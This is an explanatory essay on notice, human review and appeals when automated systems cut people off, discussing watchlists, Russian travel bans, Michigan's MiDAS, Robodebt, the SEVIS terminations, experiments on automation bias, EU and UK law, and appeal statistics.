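Governments make a similar argument for keeping terrorist watchlists secret. If an agency told people whether they were listed, a group could have each member ask and then send someone unlisted. The reasons for a listing may be more sensitive than the listing, because they can reveal an informant or an intercepted call.

Telling people that they are not on a watchlist can reveal who is. Of the roughly 20,000 travel complaints that GAO examined, only 289 involved the US watchlist. If the government told everyone else that the watchlist had not caused their trouble, people who didn't get that reply could infer that it had caused theirs. To protect that information, the government has to leave thousands of unlisted people unsure whether they are on the list.

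People who are wrongly listed cannot correct the error if the reasons are kept secret. An innocent man may be able to prove that he was at work on the day an informant claims to have met him abroad, but he will not think to produce his timesheets unless he knows the date. Secrecy also harms the agency, because he may be the only person who can tell it that its information is false.

The security argument for secrecy is much weaker once an airline has refused to carry someone. The traveller already has strong reason to suspect they are listed, so confirming it reveals little, although the reasons for the listing may still need protection. After years of lawsuits, US citizens and permanent residents who are denied boarding can ask whether they are on the No Fly List and may receive an unclassified summary of the reasons.

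Such a summary states the allegation without revealing its source. Suppose a secret file records that a named informant saw the traveller with a recruiter at a house in Istanbul on 3 May 2024. The summary could read "In May 2024 you met a recruiter for a terrorist group in Istanbul." The traveller could respond with a passport that contains no Turkish stamp, or explain that the meeting was a cousin's wedding. If the summary read only "You have associated with people of concern", he would have no specific claim to answer. An official can test a draft by asking whether an innocent person could name a document or witness that would disprove it.

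Sometimes any honest summary would identify the source, because only one person could have known the fact. British courts handle some security cases with special advocates, who are security-cleared lawyers that see the secret evidence and challenge it on the person's behalf. Once they have seen it, they generally cannot discuss it with the person, so they may spot a weak source but have no way of learning about the wedding. A judge who reads the file alone has the same difficulty, and no advocate to look for faults. Both are better than no independent check, but neither replaces telling the person the allegation.

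### Notices that never arrive

A complete notice is useless if it does not reach the person in time, as a recent Russian case illustrates. A Moscow man owed just over 93,000 roubles (about $1,100) on a loan. A court bailiff opened a case and banned him from leaving the country. An official made this decision, and border guards then enforced it at passport control.

The man received no notice, and nothing about the case appeared in his account on the Gosuslugi state website. He found out about the ban at Moscow's Domodedovo airport on his way to Turkey. According to Life.ru's *Верховный суд обязал приставов вернуть россиянину 139 тысяч за сорванный тур* (2026), he first persuaded a court that the ban was unlawful, then sued for the cost of the holiday. The trial court awarded him 139,000 roubles for the tour and 5,000 for distress, but refused his taxi fares because he had no receipts.

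The Moscow City Court overturned the award, reasoning that a bailiff's unlawful act does not by itself prove that the bailiff caused a loss, and a higher court agreed. On 28 October 2026 the Russian Supreme Court announced that it had restored the award. It found a direct link between the missing notice and the loss, because the man could have cancelled the trip in advance if he had known about the ban.

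In November BFM.ru's *Верховный суд разрешил взыскивать с приставов ущерб за несостоявшиеся поездки* (2026) reported more broadly that bailiffs may not restrict travel at all without proper notice. The court's own announcement concerns compensation, so the ruling better supports a claim after a lost holiday than a demand at the airport to board the plane. Compensation is also uncertain in practice. BFM.ru interviewed another Muscovite, Boris Aksenov, whose family holiday was spoiled by a ban he had not been told about. The state dismissed the bailiff and an investigator but never repaid him.

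A few days' warning can give a debtor time to pay and have a travel ban lifted before the trip. In September 2026 a man in Tatarstan learned through Gosuslugi, five days before his flight, that he was banned from travelling over a debt of 663,000 roubles, according to KazanFirst's *Неприятный сюрприз перед вылетом* (2026). The bailiff service advises debtors to pay at least two or three days before they travel, because staff can lift the ban only after the money reaches its account. He therefore had time to act, but a debtor who learns of a ban at passport control cannot save the trip even by paying immediately. Российская газета reports that travellers usually discover these bans at the airport.

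People who are notified late can also lose the chance to avoid enforcement. In a case that the Russian Supreme Court described in September 2026, a man said he had missed the deadline for paying a debt voluntarily because nobody had told him about the proceedings. A bailiff took the money from his long-term bank deposit, so the deposit closed early and he lost interest.

Laws often treat a notice as delivered after a fixed time, whether or not anyone has read it. Russia, for example, treats a draft summons as delivered seven days after posting. This stops people from escaping a duty by ignoring their mail, but it also means that deadlines start running for people who never received the notice. Suppose the courier's suspension letter is dated 1 June and gives her 30 days to appeal. If she learns of it on 22 June, when the police stop her van, she has nine days left. A fairer rule would let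 her restart the 30 days by showing that the letter went to another address.

Her letter went to the wrong address because the agency took the address from the debtor's entry. When a match is false, that address belongs to the other person, so the mistake that causes the cut-off also misdirects the warning. The agency should write to the address the driver gave it and include enough detail, such as the debtor's month of birth, for her to recognise that the debt belongs to someone else.

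Using a second channel also helps. If letters fail to reach 10 per cent of people, text messages fail to reach 15 per cent, and the failures are independent, both fail for 1.5 per cent. The real figure will be higher, because someone who has just moved or cannot pay a phone bill may miss both. An agency can measure this figure by asking people who contest a cut-off how they first heard about it, and counting how many heard from a police officer, border guard or shop assistant.

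## Human review before the cut-off

Human review before the courier's suspension took effect might have prevented it, whereas a letter sent to the right address would only have told her sooner. If a clerk had compared the full dates of birth, the courier would have kept her licence. But a clerk who saw only the matching name and birth year that the program had used would probably have approved the suspension.

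A reviewer needs four things to change an outcome:

- enough time to read the file
- evidence that the system did not use, such as a full birth date or the person's own account
- authority to stop the cut-off
- no penalty for stopping it, such as a missed target or an extra form

If a system flags 1,000 people, 200 of them wrongly, and reviewers catch 30 per cent of the wrong flags, they prevent 60 wrong cut-offs and 140 remain. Even if the reviewers never clear anyone who was rightly flagged, about 15 per cent of the 940 cut-offs are wrong, compared with 20 per cent without review. At ten minutes a file, reviewing all 1,000 takes about 167 hours, or nearly three hours for each wrong cut-off prevented.

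Improving the system's own rule also helps. If a better rule halved the wrong flags to 100, the same reviewers would leave 70 wrong cut-offs. When listed people are rare, most flags are wrong before any review. In the earlier bank example, which had about 1,000 false matches, these reviewers would leave about 700 wrong cut-offs.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a fixed-rule system that looked for fraud in benefit claims. The agency had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). A consultant had also recommended automation because staff thought fraud findings were too harsh and were reluctant to make them, according to *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan).

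MiDAS compared claims with the wages that employers reported each quarter. If an employer did not say which weeks the wages covered, the program spread them evenly over all 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost the job and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned $500 a week while claiming them.

The program then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. If the claimant did not answer within 10 days, or 14 by post, MiDAS recorded fraud. It also recorded fraud if the claimant chose certain answers, such as "I needed the money", even if they had also denied giving false information on purpose. Michigan law defines fraud as intentional, but the program could not judge intent. A fraud finding ended any current benefits and brought a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, which the agency could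 collect from tax refunds and wages.

The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results.

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Number reversed (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer program alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
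| Program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

A reversal meant the agency withdrew the accusation of fraud. In most of these cases, the person had received too much in benefits but had not intended to cheat.

Findings that involved staff were wrong about half as often as those that did not, which suggests that staff helped. But cases were not assigned to investigators at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Even with staff involved, 44 per cent of findings were wrong, which is a very high error rate for accusations.

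Partway through the review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that averaging wages lay behind 72 per cent of the reversals in cases with staff involvement. An investigator who opened the file and saw $500 a week had the same false figure as the program. Staff also followed the same decision rules as the program when they decided cases themselves, which left them little freedom to disagree.

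A human examiner opened a fraud case against Patti Jo Cahoo in May 2014, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. She says she did not see it, although someone checked the account 22 times over the following year. The agency found her guilty of fraud because she had not replied, and no one had to ask whether she had meant to deceive. It demanded $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380.

The often-quoted error rate of 93 per cent for MiDAS comes from an earlier review that covered only some cases, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. It is also unclear what share of findings the program made alone, because the final review's count implies 64 per cent while the court cites an agency estimate of 14.8 per cent. The two figures probably rest on different definitions, since staff and software could each carry out separate stages of the same case.

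The agency stopped letting the program decide fraud cases in August 2015. Examiners later overturned every finding that rested on an unanswered questionnaire.

### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme that demanded repayment of welfare benefits. Australia's Department of Human Services compared the income people had reported while on benefits with the income employers had reported to the tax office. If the two differed and the person did not explain why, the program also followed a fixed rule and averaged the employer's figure over the period of employment.

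Australian law bases benefits on what someone actually earns each fortnight, so averaging could show a debt that did not exist. For example, a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a tax year, A$26,000 in total, then loses his job. He claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports no income. But his employer has listed him as employed for the whole year, so the program divides A$26,000 by 26 and counts A$1,000 as his income for every fortnight.

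Under simplified benefit rules, he can earn A$300 a fortnight without losing any benefit, then loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that limit. The program therefore calculates an overpayment of A$350 a fortnight, half of the A$700 above the limit. Over 13 fortnights that makes A$4,550, and a 10 per cent penalty raises it to A$5,005, although he owes nothing.

The department had compared these records for years but used the differences only to decide whom to investigate. The acting Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) that the comparison found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, of which staff investigated the 20,000 or so with the highest risk. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, used legal powers to get exact payment details from the employer. For 2016–17 the department planned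 783,000 reviews, about 39 times as many, and staff no longer asked employers for these details.

The recipient now had to find the evidence, sometimes from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Officials left the compliance team's phone number out of the letters so that people would reply online. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme reported these details, and its overview appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people had made contact, so the department could have expected to average the income of most of those who did not.

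The expansion also reached people who were less likely to owe anything, because staff had already examined the most suspicious files from each year. Those files had probably accounted for most of the money that could properly be recovered.

One woman, whom the Ombudsman calls Ms C, received a debt of A$4,386.09 after the program averaged her income. She could not easily get payslips because one employer had closed and another had archived its records. She asked for a reassessment in November 2016, and a debt collector demanded immediate payment five weeks later. When staff recalculated the debt in January, it fell by 88 per cent, to A$507.55.

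The Ombudsman concluded in 2017 that the debts were accurate on the information the department had. The Royal Commission later called averaging "patently unreliable" and criticised the Ombudsman's office for failing to hinder the scheme. A debt calculated correctly from the data on file can still be wrong if nobody has collected a key fact, in this case when the person earned the money.

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Commission's finding that "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm". But putting staff back would not have been enough. During an interim stage that began in July 2015, staff applied the new approach by hand to 100,000 discrepancies. People who replied could explain themselves to an officer, which helped, but officers relied on the same tax office figures for those who did not reply. An individual officer also could not easily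 have refused to use averaging. The department's policy colleagues had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging might conflict with the law, and the proposal that went to the cabinet did not mention the problem.

The government stopped raising debts from income averaging alone in November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). A Federal Court judge later put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, demanded from about 433,000 people.

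### The 2025 termination of US student records

US officials carried out a prior review in spring 2025, but thousands of foreign students still had their records terminated in the Student and Exchange Visitor Information System (SEVIS). Universities and immigration officers use this database, run by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), to check a foreign student's status. The office in charge of SEVIS had itself terminated about six records in 2024. The government terminated about 5,500 from January to early May 2025.

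The Department of Homeland Security ran just under 1.3 million students' names in batches through the National Crime Information Center, a police database, and more than 16,000 produced a hit. Between 10 and 20 federal employees, with help from contractors, spent two to three weeks reducing the hits to just over 6,400. Andre Watson, a senior official at the department, gave this account under questioning on 29 April 2025, and the transcript is part of *Patel v. Lyons* (2025) in the US District Court for the District of Columbia.

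Those figures give a rough estimate of three to nine minutes per hit. Ten people working 40 hours a week for two weeks would have 800 hours for the 16,000 hits, and 20 people working for three weeks would have 2,400. Contractors would have added to this time, and running the searches would have used some of it.

The final decisions were much faster. On the afternoon of 1 April, Watson emailed a batch of 735 names to the State Department, which issues visas. It replied in less than 24 hours, listing the students with valid visas and asking Homeland Security to terminate the records of those without one. Fifteen minutes later, a Homeland Security official ordered staff to terminate the records of everyone in the batch. That interval works out to about 1.2 seconds per name, though staff had looked at the records earlier.

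The review was good at finding false matches. Staff discarded roughly 60 per cent of more than 16,000 hits, and a later check found only 23 false matches among the rest. But a police record that does belong to a student does not necessarily justify ending the student's status, because the police database includes missing persons and people who were arrested but never charged.

Akshar Patel, the student in the case, had received a citation for reckless driving. His entry showed that a court had dismissed the case, and he had told the government about it at least twice. Another student, Mansi Reddy Bushireddy, lost her record over a shoplifting charge even though the entry read "DISMISSED". Under the regulations, a conviction generally counts as a failure to maintain status only if it is for a violent crime that carries a possible sentence of more than a year.

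Watson testified that his staff had reviewed the hits case by case and sorted them by charge and outcome. But every name his department sent to the State Department came back, and according to the American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy*, it is unclear whether the review spared anyone. Lack of time was therefore only part of the problem. In Bushireddy's case, the reviewers had the decisive fact, but it did not change the outcome.

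Students sued across the country, and many judges ordered ICE to restore individual records. On 25 April the government reactivated the terminated records all at once, according to AIP. The government argued in court that a termination had only been a "red flag" for further checks. In March 2026 a judge of the US District Court for the District of Columbia rejected that argument in *Bushireddy v. Lyons*, because the government had told students in the plaintiff's position, on its own website, to apply for reinstatement or leave immediately. The judge held that the termination was arbitrary, and another judge of the same court reached the same result that July in *Mashatti v. Lyons* (2026).

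The State Department had also revoked more than 3,000 valid visas and apparently did not restore them when ICE reactivated the records. A student in that position may stay in the United States but needs a new visa to return after a trip abroad.

### Experiments on algorithmic advice

In these three cases, nobody planned a fair comparison between decisions made with and without a reviewer. Researchers can make that comparison in experiments, usually by deliberately giving participants wrong advice.

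In 2025 Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, to diagnose six written cases in 75 minutes. Half could consult unaltered advice from ChatGPT. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. The first group scored 84.9 per cent and the second 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was about 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, accuracy on those fell by roughly 28 points. The trial was small, but its doctors had far more expertise, and probably more time per case, than a clerk checking a list of flags.

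A fluent explanation can make bad advice more convincing. In another 2025 experiment, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself. A bank that uses a language model to summarise alerts should therefore link each statement in the summary to the transaction or record behind it.

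Reviewers may also accept a system's mistakes because disagreeing takes more work. In 2025, Beck, Eckman and colleagues gave 2,784 people an image-labelling task with suggestions from an AI system. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct each error they reported than when they only had to report it. An agency creates the same incentive to accept the system's suggestion if it requires a written justification for clearing someone but only a click for cutting them off.

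In an experiment that Gaudeul and colleagues reported in 2024, about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from either a fair system or one that discriminated. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice. A reviewer sees one applicant at a time, so a bias that appears only across hundreds of decisions is hard to notice.

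However, people do not always defer to computers. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands with 2,854 participants, including 1,345 civil servants. Participants followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert. Replacing a software recommendation with an expert's might therefore not make reviewers more critical.

In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Adding a person tended to help when people were better at the task than the system, and to hurt when the system was better. That fits the Michigan results, because a reviewer with the actual pay dates could have improved on the program, while an investigator with only an averaged wage could hardly have done so.

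These experiments are weak evidence of how many wrong cut-offs a real reviewer would catch. Participants knew they were in a study, the researchers often planted more errors than a working system would produce, and nobody risked a reprimand for disagreeing. The 30 per cent in the earlier calculation is an assumption that each organisation has to replace with its own measurement.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

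Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that requiring a human reviewer can make matters worse. His *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examined 41 policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and others required human involvement to be "meaningful". All relied on people to supervise algorithms effectively, although research suggested that they often cannot.

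Green concludes from this that an agency can answer objections to a faulty system's accuracy and fairness by promising that a person will make the final decision. The agency can then adopt the system without fixing it, when it might otherwise have had to abandon it. When the system harms someone, the agency and its vendor can blame the reviewer, who had little power to prevent the harm.

For example, when the judge suggested that a hit in the police database could not justify a student's termination on its own, Watson cited the case-by-case review, which made the process sound safer than it was.

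Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to explain why the decision is suitable for one at all and provide evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then decide whether to approve the proposal. Under this rule, Michigan would have had to test whether investigators could recognise an innocent claimant from the information in a MiDAS file.

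Evidence from a trial may not hold once the caseload grows. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green pointed to tight schedules and heavy caseloads when discussing decisions to ban Gmail accounts. An agency could pass the test with each reviewer handling ten files a day, then assign them a hundred. The approval would have to set a maximum caseload and require a new test before the agency could exceed it.

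Green argues against treating the reviewer as a reason to launch the system. This does not justify removing reviewers from a system already in use, which would add 60 wrong cut-offs in the example of 1,000 flags.

### When review helps

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided unusually good evidence in favour of human review. Staff on the county's child-protection hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate, using a machine-learning model that scores the risk to each child. For a time, the software miscalculated some scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later worked out the correct scores and compared them with the staff's decisions. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault.

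These workers had information that the model lacked, including what the caller had said. They could also override its scores, although overriding the highest ones required a supervisor's approval. Cheng and colleagues found in 2022 that following the model alone would have produced a 20-point gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases the county investigated, compared with 9 points when staff made the decisions.

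Giving reviewers the power to overrule an automated system does not guarantee good decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied US judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the rest did better. Because an average would hide the successful reviewers, an agency with enough data could compare reviewers individually and find out which evidence the best ones use.

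A hotline worker talking to a caller can judge a case much better than someone checking a spreadsheet of matches. When a cut-off is based on a list, reviewers can come closest to this by contacting the person before acting. A short call to the courier would have revealed her full date of birth.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has a legal or similarly significant effect. It allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when a law authorises them or when the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

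A company can often cut someone off automatically and offer human review afterwards. If a person reviews the decision first, it may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives the company a reason to employ a reviewer who does very little. European regulators have tried to prevent this with guidance that requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data.

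The SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 closed a related gap by treating a credit score as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A German lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit bureau. If the score had not counted as a decision, the applicant would have had no effective claim against SCHUFA, and the lender might not have known how the score worked. The bureau still has its duties when a loan officer reviews the application but nearly always follows the score. Whether a particular lender relies on the score that heavily is a question of fact, and national law may still authorise the scoring.

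Uber closed drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud, and the drivers took the company to court. Uber said that specialist staff had examined each case, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal did not accept it in April 2023, because Uber had not shown what qualifications the staff had or how they had assessed the drivers' circumstances. The court described the staff's role as little more than symbolic. Someone contesting a cut-off in the EU can use that reasoning to ask for details of the review, not just a statement that it happened.

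Britain has loosened the rule it inherited from the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally allows significant automated decisions as long as the organisation informs the person, lets them respond and contest the result, and provides human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". A British lender can therefore automate refusals more freely than before, so more human review may happen only after someone objects.

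The EU's AI Act sets more detailed duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many that assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act also mentions automation bias. People significantly affected by a decision can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

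These duties have not yet taken effect. An amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The right to an explanation applies only to high-risk systems, so people probably cannot rely on it before December 2027 either.

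Many systems that cut people off will remain outside the Act even then. Its definition of AI generally excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so a new MiDAS or Robodebt might not count. The Act treats credit scoring as high-risk but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, and suspected fraud is a common reason for closing a bank account. Article 22 applies to both fixed rules and learned models, and it has no such exception for fraud detection.

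### Testing a review

An organisation can measure its reviewers' performance by adding files with known faults to their normal work. If they catch 30 of 100 such files, their true detection rate is probably between about 21 and 39 per cent. The files should contain different kinds of fault. The reviewers of the student records, for example, might have caught nearly all of 50 false matches but very few of 50 accurate records that did not justify a cut-off.

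The share of flags that reviewers overturn is less informative. A rate of 6 per cent could mean that they caught all the wrong flags or, as in the example at the start, missed 140 out of 200. A rate close to zero is a warning sign if later appeals often succeed.

The number of reviewers should depend on the number of flags. A system that flags 1,000 people a day needs about 24 reviewers if each file takes ten minutes and each reviewer has seven hours a day for reviews. If the organisation cannot afford them, it can reduce the number of flags, as Australia once did by investigating only the riskiest 20,000 discrepancies a year. It can also hold back each cut-off until someone has reviewed the file, so that a backlog delays cut-offs instead of letting them through without review.

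Reviewers should also see the evidence before the system's conclusion when that is practical. A clerk could compare the courier's record with the debtor's and write down whether they seem to match before learning that the program had matched them. Approving a cut-off should take as much paperwork as stopping one.

Someone contesting a cut-off should ask for the review log, including who opened the file, how long they had it open and which records they consulted. In MiDAS, the word "batch" beside a stage of a case meant that the program had completed that stage. A claimant's lawyer who knew this could see which stages had involved no person, but a staff member's name in the same place did not prove that anyone had weighed the evidence.

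## Appeals, complaints and lawsuits

Even after a lawyer proves that nobody weighed the evidence, the claimant still needs someone with the power to reverse the decision, such as the organisation that cut her off, an ombudsman or a court. Each can correct only some faults, and their published results don't reliably show how many cut-offs were wrong.

### What an appeal can correct

An appeal can correct a false match or an untrue fact if the person deciding it has the evidence and can change the record. The clerk in the courier's case met both conditions for her licence, but not for her credit file.

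A harsh rule is harder to challenge than a mistake in applying it. If a state suspends the licence of anyone whose fine is 90 days overdue, a driver who is 91 days late will usually lose her appeal, because the reviewer asks only whether the agency applied the rule correctly. To change the rule, a legislature must amend it or a court must find it unlawful.

The outcome also depends on how far the reviewer defers to the original decision. Suppose an informant says a man attended a meeting, and the man denies it. A reviewer who decides the case afresh might believe the man. Many courts that review government agencies ask whether a reasonable official could have reached the decision on that evidence, and a reasonable official could have believed the informant. The man would then lose even though no judge had found that he was at the meeting.

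### Why success rates mislead

Suppose an agency cuts off 1,000 people, 200 of them wrongly. Appeals come from 30 of the 200 people wrongly cut off (15 per cent) and 16 of the 800 rightly cut off (2 per cent). The agency decides every appeal correctly, so 30 of the 46 succeed, or 65 per cent.

Of the agency's 1,000 decisions, 200 (20 per cent) are wrong. The agency has reversed only 30, so 170 wrong cut-offs still stand. A critic might conclude that 65 per cent of the decisions are wrong, and the agency might reply that it has reversed only 3 per cent.

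The success rate of appeals depends on both how many mistakes the agency makes and who appeals. In the table, the first percentage in brackets is the share of people wrongly cut off who appeal, and the second is the share of people rightly cut off who appeal.

| Situation | Wrong cut-offs | Appeals | Successful appeals | Success rate | Wrong cut-offs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example (15%, 2%) | 200 | 46 | 30 | 65% | 170 |
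| Clearer notices (60%, 2%) | 200 | 136 | 120 | 88% | 80 |
| Easier appeals for everyone (60%, 20%) | 200 | 280 | 120 | 43% | 80 |
| Half as many errors (15%, 2%) | 100 | 33 | 15 | 45% | 85 |

Clearer notices raise the success rate to 88 per cent, which looks worse for the agency even though far fewer wrong cut-offs stand. The last two rows have almost the same success rate, but one agency makes twice as many mistakes as the other. In practice, agencies also reject some good appeals. If the agency in the original example accepted only 18 of the 30 good ones, its success rate would fall to 39 per cent and 182 wrong cut-offs would stand.

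Successful appeals show the minimum number of wrong decisions. If an agency correctly reverses 30 decisions on appeal, at least 30 were wrong. To find any others, it has to re-examine cases that nobody appealed. Michigan did this with its unemployment fraud findings and reversed about 70 per cent of the unappealed ones.

A random sample would usually be enough. In the original example, 170 of the 954 people who did not appeal, or about 18 per cent, were wrongly cut off. Re-examining 400 of the 954 cases would normally give an estimate within four percentage points of that figure.

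### Medicare Advantage denials

Health insurance provides some of the best statistics on appeals. Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to the US government's Medicare insurance. They require doctors to get approval, known as prior authorisation, before many treatments. Insurers use artificial intelligence to review some requests, but the published figures do not separate automated decisions from staff decisions.

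Medicare Advantage plans denied 4.1 million prior authorisation requests in full or in part in 2024, or 7.7 per cent of the total, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a US health policy research organisation. Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5 per cent of those denials, and the plans fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of the appealed denials.

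Multiplying the two percentages shows that about 9 per cent of all denials, or 380,000, were reversed on appeal. Another 3.6 million denials were never appealed, and nobody knows how many of those were wrong. A reversal does not always mean the first decision was bad, because a doctor may have left a document out of the original request and sent it with the appeal.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives the latest figures, for 2025. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12 per cent of non-urgent requests and reversed 67 per cent of the denials that people appealed. These figures cover only six large insurers and give more weight to those with more members, so they do not prove that denials rose or reversals fell after 2024. Reversal rates among the six ranged from 40 per cent at Kaiser Permanente to more than 90 per cent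 at Centene.

When a US Medicare Advantage plan rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Medicaid managed care plans and federal marketplace plans have no automatic outside medical review, and in 2025 they reversed a smaller share of appealed denials than Medicare Advantage plans did, at 47 per cent and 43 per cent respectively. Federal inspectors have suggested that Medicare Advantage plans may look harder at an appeal because an outsider will check any rejection. The plans also differ in their patients and services, so this is only a possible explanation. Automatic review also helps people who would have given up after losing the first appeal.

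The pattern is more extreme for skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after a hospital stay. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general, examined decisions that 19 insurers made in June 2024. The insurers denied 12 per cent of admission requests. Patients and providers appealed 18 per cent of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95 per cent of those appealed, or about 17 per cent of all denials.

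One contractor, naviHealth, handled half of the requests and denied 14 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent when insurers made the decision. Insurers reversed 97 per cent of its denials that were appealed. The inspector general concluded that some patients had initially been refused care they needed, and was concerned about the denials that nobody had appealed. ADvancing States' *Office of Evaluation and Inspections Data Briefs* gives lower reversal rates for other care after a hospital stay, at 36 per cent for long-term hospitals and 43 per cent for inpatient rehabilitation.

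Patients denied treatment often have a doctor who knows the system and can appeal for them, yet about 88 per cent of denials in 2024 went unchallenged. Someone who loses a bank account or a driving licence usually has no such professional to help.

### Redress for air travellers

The US government's redress programme for travellers has three stages. In the first, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) asks the Threat Screening Center whether the traveller matches a watchlist entry. If so, the center consults the agency that nominated the person and decides whether to keep the entry.

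The second and third stages are open only to US citizens and permanent residents who were denied boarding because of the No Fly List. At the second stage, they can learn that they are on the list, ask for an unclassified summary of the reasons and send a response. The center may then remove them. If it doesn't, the case goes to the third stage, where the head of TSA can keep them on the list, remove them or send the case back. Someone who loses can ask a federal appeals court to review the order. People on other parts of the watchlist, such as the Selectee List, generally never learn their status.

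The 289 watchlist-related inquiries that GAO counted between December 2021 and September 2023, out of roughly 20,000 in all, ended as follows.

| Outcome | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the entry | 171 | 59% |
| Removed from the watchlist | 88 | 31% |
| Misidentified as a listed person | 21 | 7% |
| Moved to a less restrictive part of the watchlist | 9 | 3% |

Leaving out the 21 who were never on the watchlist, 97 of 268 people (36 per cent) had their entry removed or downgraded. This is a high rate of change for a list with such serious effects, but it is not an error rate, because the center may have had good reason to list someone who later cut ties with a suspect. Some of the 171 unchanged entries could still be wrong, since the center was reviewing its own list and the travellers did not yet know the case against them.

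Only nine people used the second stage to request more information about why they were listed. By the end of September 2023, the government had moved one of them off the No Fly List to a lower category, and the other eight cases were still open. One person appealed to the third stage and remained on the list.

The process had no overall time limits, and GAO recommended setting some. The agencies agreed with GAO's 24 recommendations, but 23 were still open in August 2025.

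A lawsuit can prompt a quicker review. Under an informal policy, if someone sues after seeking redress over the watchlist, the center gives the relevant agencies 10 days to send any new information about that person. It may then remove the entry before a judge rules. Freedom of information requests and complaints to ombudsmen achieve less, because agencies can refuse to confirm or deny that they hold watchlist records, and the ombudsman's offices at TSA and the border agency send people back to the redress programme.

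### The 2014 ruling on disclosure

Until 2015, the redress programme's final response was a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that the traveller was on any list. Thirteen US citizens whom airlines had refused to carry challenged this in *Latif v. Holder* (2014), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon.

Ayman Latif, a former US marine, could not fly home from Egypt for the medical assessments required for his disability benefits, and his payments fell from $899 a month to nothing. Raymond Knaeble, an army veteran, lost a job offer in Qatar because he could not fly to a medical examination. The government did not contest these accounts at that stage of the case.

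Judge Anna Brown applied the usual American test for fair procedure, which weighs the person's interest against the government's and considers the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards. National security counted heavily in the government's favour. But the travellers had received no reasons or evidence, and an agency needed only reasonable suspicion to put them on the watchlist, so simple factual errors with easy explanations could go uncorrected indefinitely. Brown called the process "wholly ineffective" and held that it violated the Constitution.

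The government had to tell these travellers whether they were on the No Fly List and give them enough of the reasons to respond with relevant evidence. Brown suggested that it give them an unclassified summary or show the information to a lawyer with security clearance. The government could withhold information only after considering the individual case, and a court had to be able to review that decision.

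The government later removed seven of the thirteen plaintiffs from the list and sent the others written explanations, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Latif v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The earlier redress process had left those seven on the list. This proportion can't be used to estimate how much of the whole list was wrong, because the plaintiffs had cases strong enough for the ACLU to take on.

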